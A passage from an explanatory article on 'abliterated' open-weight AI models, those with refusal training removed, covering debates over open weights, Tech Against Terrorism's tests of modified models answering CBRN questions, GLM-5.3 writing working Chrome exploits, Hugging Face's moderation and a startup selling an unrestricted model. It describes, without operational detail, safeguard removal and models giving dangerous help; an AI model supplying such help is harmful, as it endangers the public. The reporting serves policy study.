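Supporters of open weights reply that publishing them also improves safety. In an open letter in July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that open models give more people access to the technology and that a broad community of researchers can build better safeguards for these models. Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face endorsed the letter, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not. Outside researchers find flaws, and much of the research on refusal depends on open weights, but fixes help only later versions of a model.

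Companies on both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models and has agreed to buy Hugging Face, while Anthropic's closed models compete with free ones. Wright argues that American companies' fears about Chinese open models are at least as much about competition at home as about safety.

### Whether the information is already public

Another defence of modified models is that they mostly repeat what anyone could find online. Tech Against Terrorism tested this by having an AI agent run the equivalent web searches and comparing the results with the models' answers. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats that went beyond the public material. The organisation also says that small pieces of help can add up over a long conversation, and that a model may encourage someone who is hesitating.

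These results are a good reason to doubt that everything a model says can be found by searching. They are weaker evidence about abliteration, because 25 of the 27 models had not had their safety training removed. The comparison also depends on how thorough the searches were, since a patient expert might find more than an agent does in a comparable time.

The defence is weakest where a model does work instead of supplying facts. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Many people who could find a public description of the flaw couldn't write the code to exploit it.

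Evidence of actual harm is harder to find. According to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 as of 6 October 2026, more than a month after its weights were released. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. A month is a short time, though, and an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no records with a provider. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which people got practical help from AI, but that total covers at least 11 tools and does not show how many of the models were abliterated.

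### How Hugging Face draws the line

ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* recorded Hugging Face's rules in May 2026. The rules ban content designed to damage computer systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". They do not explicitly ban models that refuse less.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 with a name indicating that it was for offensive cyber operations. A month later, Stokel-Walker found that the same publisher still offered other models labelled "unrestricted" or "abliterated", including another version of GLM-5.3 that users could download only after accepting conditions. Other publishers were openly advertising models for offensive security, and one claimed to have tested its model by generating working malware. Hugging Face did not explain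 why it had removed one model and left the others.

The site's decisions would make some sense if it judged models by their stated purpose, since removing refusals doesn't by itself make a model a hacking tool. But a publisher can get around that test by renaming the model, and the site evidently did not apply it consistently. If the site instead strictly banned models that can write malicious code, it would exclude many ordinary ones, since even unmodified models helped with many of Halloran's cyberattack requests.

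The rules also allow Hugging Face to act case by case against content outside the listed categories, though ConductAtlas points out that the rules set no criteria or procedure for this. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* describes consent as a central value, especially over what users see and how others represent them. Consent is a clear guide for judging a model that makes fake images of real people, but it is less useful for a text model that answers whatever its own user asks.

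### Selling access to an abliterated model

Abliteration, a startup based in Palo Alto, California, launched an edited GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It offers access over the internet, so customers don't need the skill to edit a model or the hardware to run one. Its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, lists security testers, content moderation teams, AI researchers and defence contractors among its intended customers.

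Customers can add their own limits to the few that the company sets. An employer can use the company's "policy gateway" to restrict what staff ask for and keep records of their use. This partly meets Hartford's demand, because the customer chooses most of the rules, but the company still owns the service and can change it.

It also says that its edit changes only refusal. That would be unusual, because researchers have measured side effects in other abliterated models.

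Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that American companies were selling "access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation". Wright reports that when the service launched, no federal rule required developers to build particular safeguards into their models. The government had introduced a voluntary pre-release safety check, but open models were exempt. The investor Ejaaz Amahadeen predicted a grey market of companies selling modified versions of well-known models.

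A company that runs a model as a service can still cut off a customer, unlike the publisher of a downloadable file. Tech Against Terrorism wants legal obligations to extend to companies that run models for others. An operator's ability to investigate misuse depends partly on what it records, and Abliteration advertises that it retains no customer data by default.
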